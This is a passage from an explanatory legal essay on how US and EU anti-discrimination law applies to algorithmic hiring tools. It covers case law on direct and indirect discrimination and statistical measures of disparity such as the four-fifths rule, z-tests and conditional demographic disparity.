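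Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and their co-authors see a common test behind these cases, which is whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. Mr Hay would have been able to marry his partner but for his sexual orientation. Direct discrimination therefore requires a link between the criterion and the characteristic that is close to a fixed rule, whereas a statistical correlation is enough for indirect discrimination. They add that a combination of criteria can have such a link even when no single criterion does. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in 1995. Attendance is a weak indicator of sex among younger applicants, but everyone who left before 1995 is male. A model that gives higher scores to applicants who attended this school and left before 1995 therefore favours only men, and a developer who checks one input at a time will miss it.

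Parviainen suggests that courts could look at two proportions. If *D* is the set of applicants whom a criterion disadvantages and *G* is the protected group, these are

$$\frac{|D \cap G|}{|D|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|D \cap G|}{|G|}$$

The left-hand figure is the share of disadvantaged applicants who belong to the group, and the right-hand figure is the share of the group that the criterion disadvantages. The closer either figure is to 100%, the more likely it is that the criterion and the group are inseparably linked. For pregnancy, the left-hand figure is 100%. In the retail chain's applicant pool, a rule against career breaks disadvantages 400 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men, so the left-hand figure is 400/450, or 89%, and the right-hand figure is 400/1,000, or 40%. The CJEU has never set a threshold, but this link is probably not inseparable, because men can take career breaks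 and many women do not.

The proportions can mislead when a criterion excludes almost everyone of both sexes. Parviainen applies them to a CV tool that, according to an audit, favoured applicants named Jared and those who had played lacrosse in high school. Almost no woman is called Jared, so close to 100% of women miss the bonus for that name, and Parviainen finds an inseparable link to sex. But almost no man is called Jared either. The same reasoning would make a requirement to have won a Nobel Prize in physics inseparable from sex. A better reason for calling the Jared bonus direct discrimination is that practically only men can receive it. Women do play lacrosse, and Parviainen thinks the lacrosse criterion is more likely to be indirect discrimination.

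### The reason for the practice

An employer may also discriminate directly through a criterion that is only loosely connected to a protected characteristic, if it chose the criterion because of that characteristic. The leading case is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company normally installed meters less than two metres above the ground, but in districts where most residents were Roma it put them six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a business in one of these districts and was not Roma, complained.

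The CJEU held that this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice "for reasons relating to the ethnic origin common to most of the inhabitants". It left that finding to the Bulgarian court but listed evidence that pointed towards it. The company had used the high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases it had said that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and it offered no proof of the damage, claiming this was common knowledge. The company had also treated every resident as a suspect for almost 25 years.

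This is compatible with *Dekker*, because a company can act for a reason related to ethnic origin without having a hostile purpose. If the company chose the districts because it associated Roma with theft, it would have acted for such a reason even if it sincerely wanted to stop theft.

The judgment also allowed Nikolova to sue even though she was not Roma. The directive protects anyone who is treated less favourably on a prohibited ground. An applicant of any ethnic origin could therefore complain if a tool marked her down for living in a Roma district, provided that the reason for the penalty was the residents' ethnic origin.

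### Country of birth

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a much narrower view in *Jyske Finans* (2017). Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and had become a Danish citizen in 2000. When he and his Danish-born partner applied for a car loan, the lender saw his birthplace on his driving licence and asked him, but not his partner, for a copy of his passport or residence permit. The Danish equality board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination, but a district court thought the discrimination was direct.

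The CJEU held that the lender's rule was neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. Ethnic origin depends on many factors, such as language, religion, culture and background, so country of birth alone does not establish it. A court also cannot assume that each country has only one ethnic group. The claim of indirect discrimination failed because the rule applied to everyone born outside the EU and its close partners, rather than disadvantaging a particular ethnic group. On that reasoning, an employer could program a tool to mark down everyone born outside Europe without breaching the Racial Equality Directive.

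The Danish housing judgment of December 2025 narrows this gap. The law required plans to reduce public family housing in certain deprived areas where, for five years, more than half of the residents had been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The requirement did not apply to similar areas with fewer immigrants. The CJEU repeated that birthplace or nationality alone does not establish ethnic origin. But it added that a criterion can be inseparable from ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, and that the law's preparatory documents can help to show this. For indirect discrimination, too, the disadvantage need not fall on only one ethnic group. A defendant can therefore no longer defeat a claim merely by showing that a rule is broad, a point that had counted heavily against Huskic. The Danish court still had to decide whether the housing law was discriminatory.

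Both judgments matter for models with many inputs. If ethnic origin consists of a set of factors, a model that combines birthplace, languages, surname and religious schooling may come closer to selecting by ethnic origin than the lender's single criterion did. An employer's design notes, or its written instructions to a language model, might serve as evidence, as preparatory documents do for a statute.

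### Are biased models usually direct or indirect discriminators?

According to Parviainen, most European scholars have treated biased models as a problem of indirect discrimination. Models seldom use a protected characteristic openly, and an applicant can show that a tool has unequal effects without knowing how it works. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth called a narrow focus on indirect discrimination "both normatively undesirable and legally flawed" and argued that some common forms of algorithmic bias might be direct discrimination.

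Kelly-Lyth gives an example of a criterion inseparable from sex, in which a model scores a CV lower if it names a girls' school than if it names a boys' school. An employer that told its staff to deduct five points from anyone who had attended a girls' school would discriminate directly, whatever the person adding up the points thought about women. Kelly-Lyth sees no reason for a different answer when software deducts the points.

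A more ambitious argument concerns bias that a model copies from people. British courts hold that a manager who unconsciously marks women down discriminates directly, and the CJEU's case law is broadly similar, though less explicit. When a model trained on such managers' decisions favours men, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth regard this as implicit bias in automated form, so the employer should not gain a right to justify the bias merely by automating it.

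Bornstein makes a similar argument in the United States, but there the law requires that a person intend to discriminate. That obstacle is much smaller in Europe because, as Kelly-Lyth points out, the directives state that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" without specifying who must commit it. Australian law, by contrast, requires a "person" to discriminate, so its ban may not cover decisions made entirely by software.

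One weakness in the case for treating copied bias as direct discrimination is that past decisions can be unequal for different reasons. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives two explanations for Amazon's history of hiring mostly men. Recruiters may have undervalued good female candidates, in which case the records measure ability badly and sex has influenced the model's scores. Or society may have discouraged women from technical careers, so that fewer suitable women applied. In that case, a model trained on the records would reproduce a real inequality that Amazon's recruiters had not caused, which looks more like indirect discrimination. Both explanations may be partly true, and the records alone may not show how much each contributed.

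Courts also have no settled test for unconscious bias that they could apply to a model. Judges ask, fairly intuitively, whether sex or race was a reason for what a person did. Because of this, the 2024 paper on proxy discrimination, which Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth also helped to write, leaves copied bias aside and focuses on inseparable criteria as the clearest basis for a claim.

*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes that someone discriminates directly by regarding a person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating that person badly. This is hard to apply to a model, which doesn't regard anything as a reason in the ordinary sense. Parviainen draws on a broader version of the theory to suggest that it could be enough if the characteristic shaped the process that produced the decision, for example through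 the training data. But Parviainen concedes that this may go beyond *CHEZ*, where the CJEU required that ethnic origin "determined the decision". The broader test could also make almost every model trained on real hiring records suspect, because few such records are free of past prejudice.

The argument is strongest with evidence that the original recruiters treated equally qualified women worse than men, as they did at the retail chain. If the only evidence is that women get lower scores, a court has little basis for finding that the tool copied anyone's bias, and indirect discrimination is the safer claim.

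### Why a flowchart does not work

Weerts, Xenidis and their co-authors, who describe the law as "not a decision tree" in their subtitle, give reasons not to classify a biased model's discrimination as direct or indirect simply by checking whether the model uses a protected characteristic as an input. A model with no sex field can still discriminate directly if it disadvantages applicants for being pregnant. Conversely, the Dutch tax authority used citizenship as an input when it assessed the risk of fraud in childcare benefits, yet the country's data protection authority analysed this as indirect discrimination.

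The answer can also depend on which groups the court compares. If a court compares religious with non-religious employees, a ban on religious clothing appears to be indirect discrimination, because it doesn't disadvantage all religious employees. If the court instead compares employees whose religion requires special clothing with everyone else, the ban looks direct, because it disadvantages exactly the first group. In a single 2021 judgment, the CJEU held that a ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, since everyone may have a belief, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs might be, because some religions require them.

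Some software failures fit neither answer well. Suppose a video interview tool reads the faces of Black women less reliably because its developer had too few pictures of them. Race and sex are not inputs, and the scores need not reflect anyone's prejudice against Black candidates. Weerts, Xenidis and their co-authors think such facial recognition errors might count as indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth agrees that existing interpretations of direct discrimination don't seem to cover them, but finds it artificial to deny that the tool disadvantages these women on grounds of race and sex.

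### The five designs again

Three of the five designs change category, at least for some employers or some signals:

| Design | Disparate treatment in the US? | Direct discrimination in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Coded age limit | Yes | Yes, unless the exception for age applies |
| Protected characteristic as an input | Yes, but doubtful for an employer that does not know about it | Yes, whether or not the employer knows, if it significantly influenced the score |
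| Proxy chosen in order to exclude | Yes, if the applicant can prove the purpose | Yes, if the characteristic was the reason for the choice |
| Proxy that the model found | Doubtful until someone knows | Probably for signals such as a women's college; disputed for career breaks |
| Language model that reacts to names | Unsettled | Probably, if the name signals sex or ethnic origin |

iTutorGroup's alleged limits, 55 for women and 60 for men, would have been direct discrimination by both age and sex. The company could have tried to justify the age limits by a public aim, though it is hard to think of one. It could not have used the exception for age to justify the difference between women and men.

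An employer in the EU could not escape liability for a screening tool by showing that the vendor had secretly added a field for applicants' sex. Kelly-Lyth argues that the employer should be liable whether it built, bought or licensed the software.

A retail chain that rejects people with career breaks in order to hire fewer women discriminates under both US and EU law. But the 50 men it rejects have a better claim under EU law. *CHEZ* concerned ethnic origin, but its reasoning would probably let the men complain that they were harmed by a rule the chain adopted because of women's sex.

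The signals in Amazon's model fall into much the same groups as under American law, but the employer's knowledge does not matter in EU law. Attendance at a women's college is close to a perfect marker of sex, and Weerts, Xenidis and their co-authors doubt that anyone could call it an apparently neutral criterion. The word "women's" is a slightly less certain marker, because a man might have coached a women's team. British courts might not find direct discrimination in that case, because they require that a criterion disadvantage only members of the protected group. The CJEU has been more flexible, as in *Müller*, the case about large religious signs. Verbs such as "executed" and the retail chain's career breaks are not inseparable from sex, so an applicant who relies on them needs the contested argument about copied bias to show direct discrimination.

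A language model may score the same CV lower under a different name even though nobody chose to use race. The absence of that choice makes disparate treatment difficult to prove in the US, but EU law doesn't require it for direct discrimination. Parviainen doubts that anyone can test these models properly, because they may give different answers to the same input, but repeated name swaps can overcome this. A first name usually indicates sex, so a gap between Anna and Thomas is strong evidence of direct sex discrimination. A foreign surname is harder to interpret because it might suggest ethnic origin, foreign nationality or birth abroad, and an employer could cite *Jyske Finans* to argue that the model reacted to nationality or birthplace. An investigator can test that defence by stating on every CV that the applicant was born in the country and is a citizen, and then changing only the name.

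## How large a gap in outcomes does the law require, and how is it measured?

An applicant who has good evidence that a screening tool passes too few women, but cannot show that it marked her down because of her sex, can claim disparate impact in the United States or indirect discrimination in the EU. In both systems she must establish a gap between groups before the employer has to justify the tool. US law also requires her to identify the practice that caused the gap, and US courts rely heavily on statistics to decide whether the gap is real. EU law does not require her to identify the cause so exactly, and she can win without statistics.

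### The particular practice

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned salmon canneries in Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery line, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere in the business. The cannery workers relied on this contrast and blamed it on practices including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that the racial make-up of the cannery line did not show who was qualified and available for the other jobs. It also required the workers to identify the specific practices that caused the disparity, since an imbalance in the workforce could have many causes.

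In 1991 Congress reversed the part of *Wards Cove* that had made it easier for employers to justify a practice, but it still required claimants to identify the specific practice they were challenging. If a claimant demonstrates that the elements of the employer's process are "not capable of separation for analysis", however, the court may treat the whole process as a single practice. According to Kirat and colleagues, Europe has no equivalent requirement to identify a specific rule or practice, which makes it easier to start a case there.

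An employer can't answer a claim about one stage of selection by pointing to a fair result at the end. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state made employees who wanted permanent posts as welfare supervisors pass a written test before it considered their work records. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%).

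Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the state defended itself with this "bottom line". Five justices rejected the defence, reasoning that Title VII protects individuals and that promoting other Black candidates did not help someone whom a biased test had already removed. Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, argued that a disparate impact claim rests on what happens to a group, so the final result for the group should count.

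*Teal* matters for screening tools because they usually work early in the selection process. A company whose software rejects too many Black applicants can still face claims from those applicants, even if its interviewers later favour the remaining Black candidates.

### What is the practice in a model?

Title VII does not define "employment practice", and the term could apply to several things in a screening tool, including a single input. The retail chain's tool scores applicants on career breaks alone, so an applicant can identify the break as the practice. It is harder to isolate the effect of one input in a model with hundreds. The weight the model gives to a career break may depend on the applicant's degree and number of past employers, in which case no fixed share of the gap can be attributed to the break. If the developer deletes that input and retrains the model, the model may rely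 on another proxy, leaving the gap almost as large.

The cut-off may also count as an employment practice. The chain's tool gives only two scores, 0.17 and 0.24, and with the cut-off at 0.20 it passes 60% of women and 95% of men. Everyone would pass at a cut-off of 0.15 and nobody would at 0.25, so either change would remove the gap without altering the model. *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) supports treating the cut-off as a practice. Chicago had decided to draw its firefighters first from applicants who scored 89 or more on an exam, and a unanimous Supreme Court held that rejected applicants could challenge each later use of that rule as well as the original decision to adopt it. By the same logic, an employer that keeps an old cut-off in its software uses it anew in every round of hiring.

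Some tools rank candidates without a cut-off. The effective threshold is then where the recruiter stops reading, and the size of the gap in outcomes depends on where that is.

For most tools, the employment practice being challenged is probably best defined as the whole model, together with the way the employer uses its score. The 1991 Act allows courts to consult only one piece of legislative history on this question, a memorandum in the Congressional Record. The memorandum gives the example of height and weight requirements that an employer uses together to measure strength, and says that a court may analyse such "functionally-integrated" practices as one. A model's inputs fit this description well, because training sets their weights jointly. Similarly, the claimants in *Teal* challenged a written test without having to identify which questions had caused the disparity.

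An applicant may prefer to challenge the entire pipeline, but the statute can make this harder. Suppose a company screens applicants in three automated stages, and women pass each stage at 90% of the men's rate. The gap at each stage is modest, but a woman's chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of a man's. If the software logs the result of every stage, the company can argue that the elements are capable of separation, and the applicant then has to prove a gap in each. She has a better chance of using the exception for elements that can't be separated if a recruiter combined the scores with other impressions and kept no record of how.

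### Ratio and significance

Once she has a practice, the applicant needs to measure its effect. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Kirat and colleagues trace the rule to Californian guidelines of 1972. Federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), which set out how employers should test and validate their selection methods. The agencies used it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was significant "in both statistical and practical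 terms", and a larger one might not if it rested on small numbers. The Guidelines were later rescinded, but this did not change the statute.

Statistical significance addresses a different question from the ratio, namely how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an overall selection rate of *p*, the usual test statistic is

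$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1}+\dfrac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The denominator is roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if the tool treated both groups alike. If it did, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as good reason to doubt that hiring was random with respect to race, and lower courts have since used similar figures.

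Suppose a tool passes 150 of 600 men and 70 of 400 women. The selection rates are 25% and 17.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The overall rate is 22%, which gives

$$z = \frac{0.25-0.175}{\sqrt{0.22\times 0.78\times\left(\frac{1}{600}+\frac{1}{400}\right)}} \approx 2.8$$

Both measures point the same way, and the applicant has a solid start to her case.

The ratio can mislead when there are few applicants. A shop that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has an impact ratio of 0.67, but *z* is only 0.5. Hiring one more of the women would have made the rates equal.

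Software more often produces the opposite problem, a small gap that is statistically significant. Suppose a vendor's tool passes 25% of 60,000 men and 24% of 40,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.96, far above four-fifths, and *z* is about 3.6. The gap in rates is less than a seventh as large as in the smaller example, but it is much harder to explain by chance. If women had passed at the men's rate, 400 more would have gone through.

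Courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers had tested positive for cocaine in hair tests. Nearly everyone passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. The First Circuit still held that the officers had shown disparate impact, because the difference was statistically significant, and it refused to require that the gap also be large. The Second Circuit had been more demanding in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), where it discounted a statistically significant gap partly because two more successful Black candidates would have made it insignificant.

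The reasoning in *Waisome* suits small exams but gives little help to the vendor with 100,000 applicants. About 180 more women would have to pass before that gap stopped being statistically significant, compared with nine in the example with 1,000 applicants. A large sample can show that even a small gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a judge who thinks the gap is too small to matter has to say so openly instead of citing weak statistical evidence.

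*Jones* also shows that the result depends on whether a court compares pass rates or failure rates. The court compared pass rates, but Black officers failed the test at more than four times the rate of white officers. When a tool rejects very few people, the impact ratio is close to 1 almost regardless of which groups those people belong to.

### Pooling

A large employer fills many kinds of job, and the result can depend on whether an analyst adds them together. Suppose that a company uses one tool for two jobs:

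| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 128 of 400 (32%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.64, against Black applicants | 3.4 |
| Job 2 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 0.60, against Black applicants | 1.2 |
| Both jobs together | 134 of 500 (26.8%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 0.67, against white applicants | 3.3 |

Black applicants are selected at a lower rate than white applicants for each job but at a higher rate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. White applicants could use the pooled figures to show a statistically significant disparity against them, although the tool favours them in both jobs.

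An employer accused of discrimination by Black applicants would naturally cite the combined figures in the bottom row. *Teal* gives the applicants a partial answer, since nobody applied for both jobs together and a good result in one job does not help a person rejected for another. But analyzing each job separately can also hide a disparity. The gap in job 2 is not significant by itself, and a company with dozens of small vacancies might never show a significant gap in any of them.

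The Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard technique, avoids both difficulties by comparing applicants within each job and then adding up the results. In job 1, 35.6% of all applicants passed. At that rate, 142.4 of the 400 Black applicants would have passed, 14.4 more than actually did. In job 2, the expected number is 9.2 and the shortfall is 3.2. The total shortfall is 17.6 people, and when the analyst allows for chance variation in both jobs, *z* is about 3.5, this time against Black applicants.

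Comparing applicants within each job is reasonable if they freely chose which vacancy to apply for. But if the company's own software had steered Black applicants towards job 1, and job 1 paid less, this comparison would miss that part of the discrimination.

An analyst must also decide whom to count. Courts usually start with the people who applied, which is convenient for claims about software because the tool has a record of each of them. But if the employer's advertisements or requirements kept some groups from applying, the applicants poorly represent the people who might have wanted the job. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) illustrates the problem with firefighters in Brooklyn. An analyst could compare them with the population of Brooklyn, where they serve, or of New York City, where they come from. Which comparison a court chooses will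 depend on the statute and the facts.

### How a rule of thumb became a metric

Many computer scientists know disparate impact only as a formula. Watkins and colleagues attribute this to a 2015 paper on machine learning, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{selected}\mid\text{minority})}{\Pr(\text{selected}\mid\text{majority})} \le 0.8$$

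They complain that "disparate impact" then came to mean three things: a body of law, a conclusion that a court reaches after hearing evidence and defences, and now a number that a programmer can quickly compute.

They describe how the formula differs from the original rule. The Guidelines described what federal agencies would generally regard as evidence, but the formula is used as a definition. The Guidelines dealt with employment, but programmers apply the formula to any decision with a good and a bad outcome. The formula also reduces all racial and ethnic groups to two. It puts the majority's rate in the denominator, where the Guidelines put the rate of the group with the highest one. These are often the same group, but not always. If a tool passes 30% of Asian applicants, a minority, and 20% of white applicants, the majority, the Guidelines give white applicants an impact ratio of 0.67,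 while the formula gives 1.5 and flags no disparity.

Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits, which are software packages for checking models for bias, and found the 80% threshold in six of them. Aequitas also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as the false positive rate, although the Guidelines offer no support for doing so. Audit-AI's documentation called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The developers of Microsoft's Fairlearn deliberately suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues came across a data scientist who missed having one and borrowed the 80% figure from a rival package. Programmers had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times by February 2022.

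The criticism is largely right, though Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. American courts look at impact ratios, usually alongside a significance test. But it is a mistake to treat 0.8 as a pass mark. Most of these toolkits would report no problem for the vendor with 100,000 applicants, even though it could face a plausible claim in the First Circuit. And an employer whose ratio is 0.70 may still be able to defend its tool by validation, which means showing evidence that the tool measures or predicts something important to the job.

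### "Particular disadvantage"

EU law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. The directives' phrase "particular disadvantage" comes from *O'Flynn* (1996). The British authorities had refused to help O'Flynn, an Irish worker living in Britain, with the cost of burying his son in Ireland, because they paid only for funerals in the United Kingdom. The EU's court held that a rule discriminates indirectly if it is "intrinsically liable to affect migrant workers more than national workers" and so risks putting migrants at a particular disadvantage. The court could see that risk from the nature of the rule, so O'Flynn did not have to prove that the rule in fact affected a much higher proportion of migrants.

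The European Court of Justice had become used to statistics in sex discrimination cases, and it discussed them most fully in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). Seymour-Smith lost her job as a secretary after fifteen months. British law allowed claims for unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In 1985, when the government introduced that condition, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it.

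The claimants argued that anything more than a minimal difference should be enough if the statistics were reliable. The British government wanted a "markedly different impact", and the European Commission proposed statistical significance. The court did not expressly adopt any of these thresholds. It asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition, and added that a smaller gap might also be enough if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a long period. It said the 1985 figures did not appear, on their face, to show a considerable difference, but left the decision to the British courts.

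The case returned to the House of Lords, which had figures for nine years when it decided *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000). The gap was 8.5 percentage points in 1985, 8.4 in 1990 and 7.1 in 1991, the year of the dismissals. It fell to 4.3 by 1993. Lord Nicholls placed the figures in "borderline country" but thought that a difference of this size, across the whole national workforce and over seven years, was too large to dismiss. Two other judges agreed. Lord Slynn, joined by Lord Steyn, found it odd that a gap too small to count in 1985 should count in 1991, when it was slightly narrower. The women still lost because the three judges who found the gap large enough also found that the government had justified the rule.

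Five senior judges, given the same undisputed figures, split three to two on whether the gap between men and women was large enough. The impact ratio in 1985 was 0.89, which would have satisfied the four-fifths rule. If the judges had compared failure rates instead, they would have found that 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed the condition, a rate 38% higher for women. Lord Nicholls noticed that the two comparisons gave different results but left open which figures a court should use.

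For employers that use software, the EU court's remarks about when to measure a gap may prove as important as those about its size. A court can consider figures from when a rule began and later figures that show its effects. If a vendor retrains its model every few months, a test at launch is weak evidence about the version that rejected a particular applicant. But a gap that remains through successive updates begins to resemble the persistent disparity described in *Seymour-Smith*.

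Later cases have not settled how large the gap must be. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in Roma districts, the EU court said that a "particular disadvantage" need not be especially serious or obvious. In the same passage it repeated the older formula that the measure must disadvantage "far more" people with the protected characteristic than people without it. The vendor's gap of one percentage point would probably not meet that standard, although it might be enough for some American courts. The retail chain's rule on career breaks, which 95% of men and 60% of women satisfy, creates a gap that should easily meet the "far more" standard.

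### Why the European test resists automation

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) is the most influential attempt to connect these cases with software. It lists more than a dozen phrases that the EU court has used to describe a sufficient gap, from "considerably more" to "almost exclusively women". When the judges mentioned numbers, they often looked only at the people whom a rule had harmed. It was enough for a group of part-time workers to be 87% or 88% female, or for a disadvantaged group to be 80% female. One of the court's legal advisers thought that 60% would probably not be enough.

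Besides choosing a threshold, a court must decide how far the challenged rule reaches, which group it disadvantages, with whom to compare that group and what evidence to accept. Wachter and colleagues cite a case in which the EU court rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the rule applied to the whole of Germany. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the court found without figures that a preference for applicants who had done compulsory military service disadvantaged women, since only men had to serve. Judges choose among these approaches case by case, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "contextual equality".

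A developer who writes such a test into code has to make the judges' choices for them. Wachter and colleagues regard this as a problem of legitimacy as well as engineering. If companies may choose their own measure and threshold, they will tend to choose ones that their products pass. In the "not a decision tree" paper, Weerts and colleagues warn developers that the answer to what value of a fairness metric the law requires will usually be some version of "it depends".

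Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the courts' flexibility has a drawback. Judges could rely on intuition in cases about part-time work because it was well known that most part-time workers were women. People lack comparable intuitions about which verbs men and women use in their CVs, or about the combined effect of several hundred inputs. Cases about models therefore depend more on statistics, and the courts have not said clearly which statistics they want.

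### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues try to supply them. They begin with two tests that they find in the case law. Let *A* be the protected group's share of the people who passed, and *D* its share of the people who did not. The tests are

$$\text{demographic disparity: } D > A \qquad\qquad \text{negative dominance: } D > 50\% > A$$

The first test requires only that the protected group make up a larger share of the rejected than of the successful. The second requires it to be a majority of the rejected and a minority of the successful. The two tests give the same answer when the group is half the population, as women roughly are, but the second gives smaller groups less protection. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a firm with 100 white employees and ten Black ones. If the firm harms all ten Black employees, it can escape the second test by also harming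 ten white ones.

Even a slight imbalance between the numbers of male and female applicants can affect whether a judge sees a problem. The tool that passed 150 of 600 men and 70 of 400 women passed women at 70% of the rate for men. Women are 32% of those it passed and 42% of those it rejected, which is a demographic disparity, but they are not a majority of the rejected because only 40% of the applicants were women. A judge who looked for a share of women around the 80% or 87% in the older cases would see no problem with the tool.

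Wachter and colleagues recommend the first test, with an addition. Instead of looking at all applicants together, the analyst compares people who share some relevant attribute *R*, such as the job they applied for:

$$A_R = \frac{\text{protected people with } R \text{ who passed}}{\text{all people with } R \text{ who passed}} \qquad D_R = \frac{\text{protected people with } R \text{ who failed}}{\text{all people with } R \text{ who failed}}$$

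Wachter and colleagues call the excess of *D*<sub>R</sub> over *A*<sub>R</sub> conditional demographic disparity. Their main example is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. In public data on six of its departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. When Wachter and colleagues computed the shares within each department and averaged them, weighting each department by its number of applicants, the disadvantage slightly reversed, with women making up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

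In the two-job example, the same method shows a disadvantage for Black applicants. When the two jobs are pooled, Black applicants are 60% of those who passed and 47% of those who failed, so the tool appears to favour them. Within job 1 they are 72% of those who passed and 84% of those who failed, and within job 2 they are 13% and 21%. The weighted averages across the two jobs are 42% of those who passed and 53% of those who failed.

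Wachter and colleagues offer the measure as evidence for a judge, not as a test that a system passes or fails. They prefer plain percentages to significance tests, because with millions of people even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. They also advise against searching every combination of attributes, since some will show a disparity by chance. They claim that the measure fits the "best approach" in *Seymour-Smith*, which was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. The two do agree on the direction of a gap, because a group is over-represented among the rejected exactly when its pass rate is lower than everyone else's. The fit is less clear for the size of a gap, because *Seymour-Smith* compares the pass rates of men and women, while *A* and *D* also depend on how many of each applied.

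The choice of *R* is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the retail chain's tool rejects every applicant who has had a career break and passes everyone else, and the chain asks an analyst to condition on career breaks. The analyst is then conditioning on the criterion that causes the disparity. Men and women have the same pass rate within each group, so the conditional disparity is zero, even though the tool has rejected 400 women and 50 men.

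Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide which attributes are reasonable to condition on. That decision can settle the case, and it also affects the burden of proof. An employer that relies on a qualification normally has to justify doing so by showing that the job requires it. If a court conditions on the qualification when it measures the gap, the employer gets the benefit of that argument without proving it. A cautious court would therefore condition only on facts neither side disputes, such as the vacancy each person applied for, and leave everything else to the later stage of objective justification.

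### Two European decisions about algorithms

On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on how the food delivery company Deliveroo had allocated work to its Italian riders. Riders booked their sessions for the coming week on Mondays. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., others from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m. The statistics measured how often a rider worked at peak times and how reliably the rider turned up. Riders who missed a booked session, or cancelled less than 24 hours before it, could lose points and therefore the chance to book good sessions later.

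Three trade unions complained that the system penalised riders who went on strike. The court agreed that this was indirect discrimination, because the software treated every late cancellation alike, whether the rider was on strike, ill or had forgotten. It noted that Deliveroo corrected the statistics for certain accidents at work and for platform failures, so the company could have taken riders' reasons into account. The protected ground was personal belief, which the court read to include trade union membership and activity. The court ordered Deliveroo, which had by then stopped using the system, to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision.

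The unions won without any figures on how many strikers had lost points. As in *O'Flynn*, the court inferred from an easily understood rule whom it was liable to harm. Deliveroo weakened its own case by failing to explain in detail how the ranking worked. The decision is a limited precedent for hiring tools because it comes from a court of first instance and concerns people who already worked through the platform. More importantly, it is harder to tell whom a learned model is likely to harm than whom a rule about late cancellations is likely to harm.

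In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex in showing job advertisements and had not justified it. Meta uses a learned model to decide which users see each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements on Facebook without asking the company to favour either sex, and the model showed those for typically female occupations mostly to women. The Institute's decisions are not legally binding.

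The evidence here was statistical, because the only way to discover what the algorithm did was to run advertisements and count who saw them. Nobody had applied yet, so there were no selection rates of the kind that US enforcement agencies compare. Instead, the evidence compared men and women who might have seen a vacancy, and those who never heard about it were the ones disadvantaged.

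## Can a tool's accuracy justify unequal outcomes?

An employer whose tool passes fewer women than men can still win its case by justifying the tool. It will naturally argue that the tool is accurate, meaning that the people it passes generally do better at the job than the people it rejects would have done. Accuracy helps under both US and EU law but is not enough under either. The employer has to show that the tool predicts something that matters in the job, and it can still lose if another method would have worked as well with a smaller gap between men and women.

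### Job related and necessary

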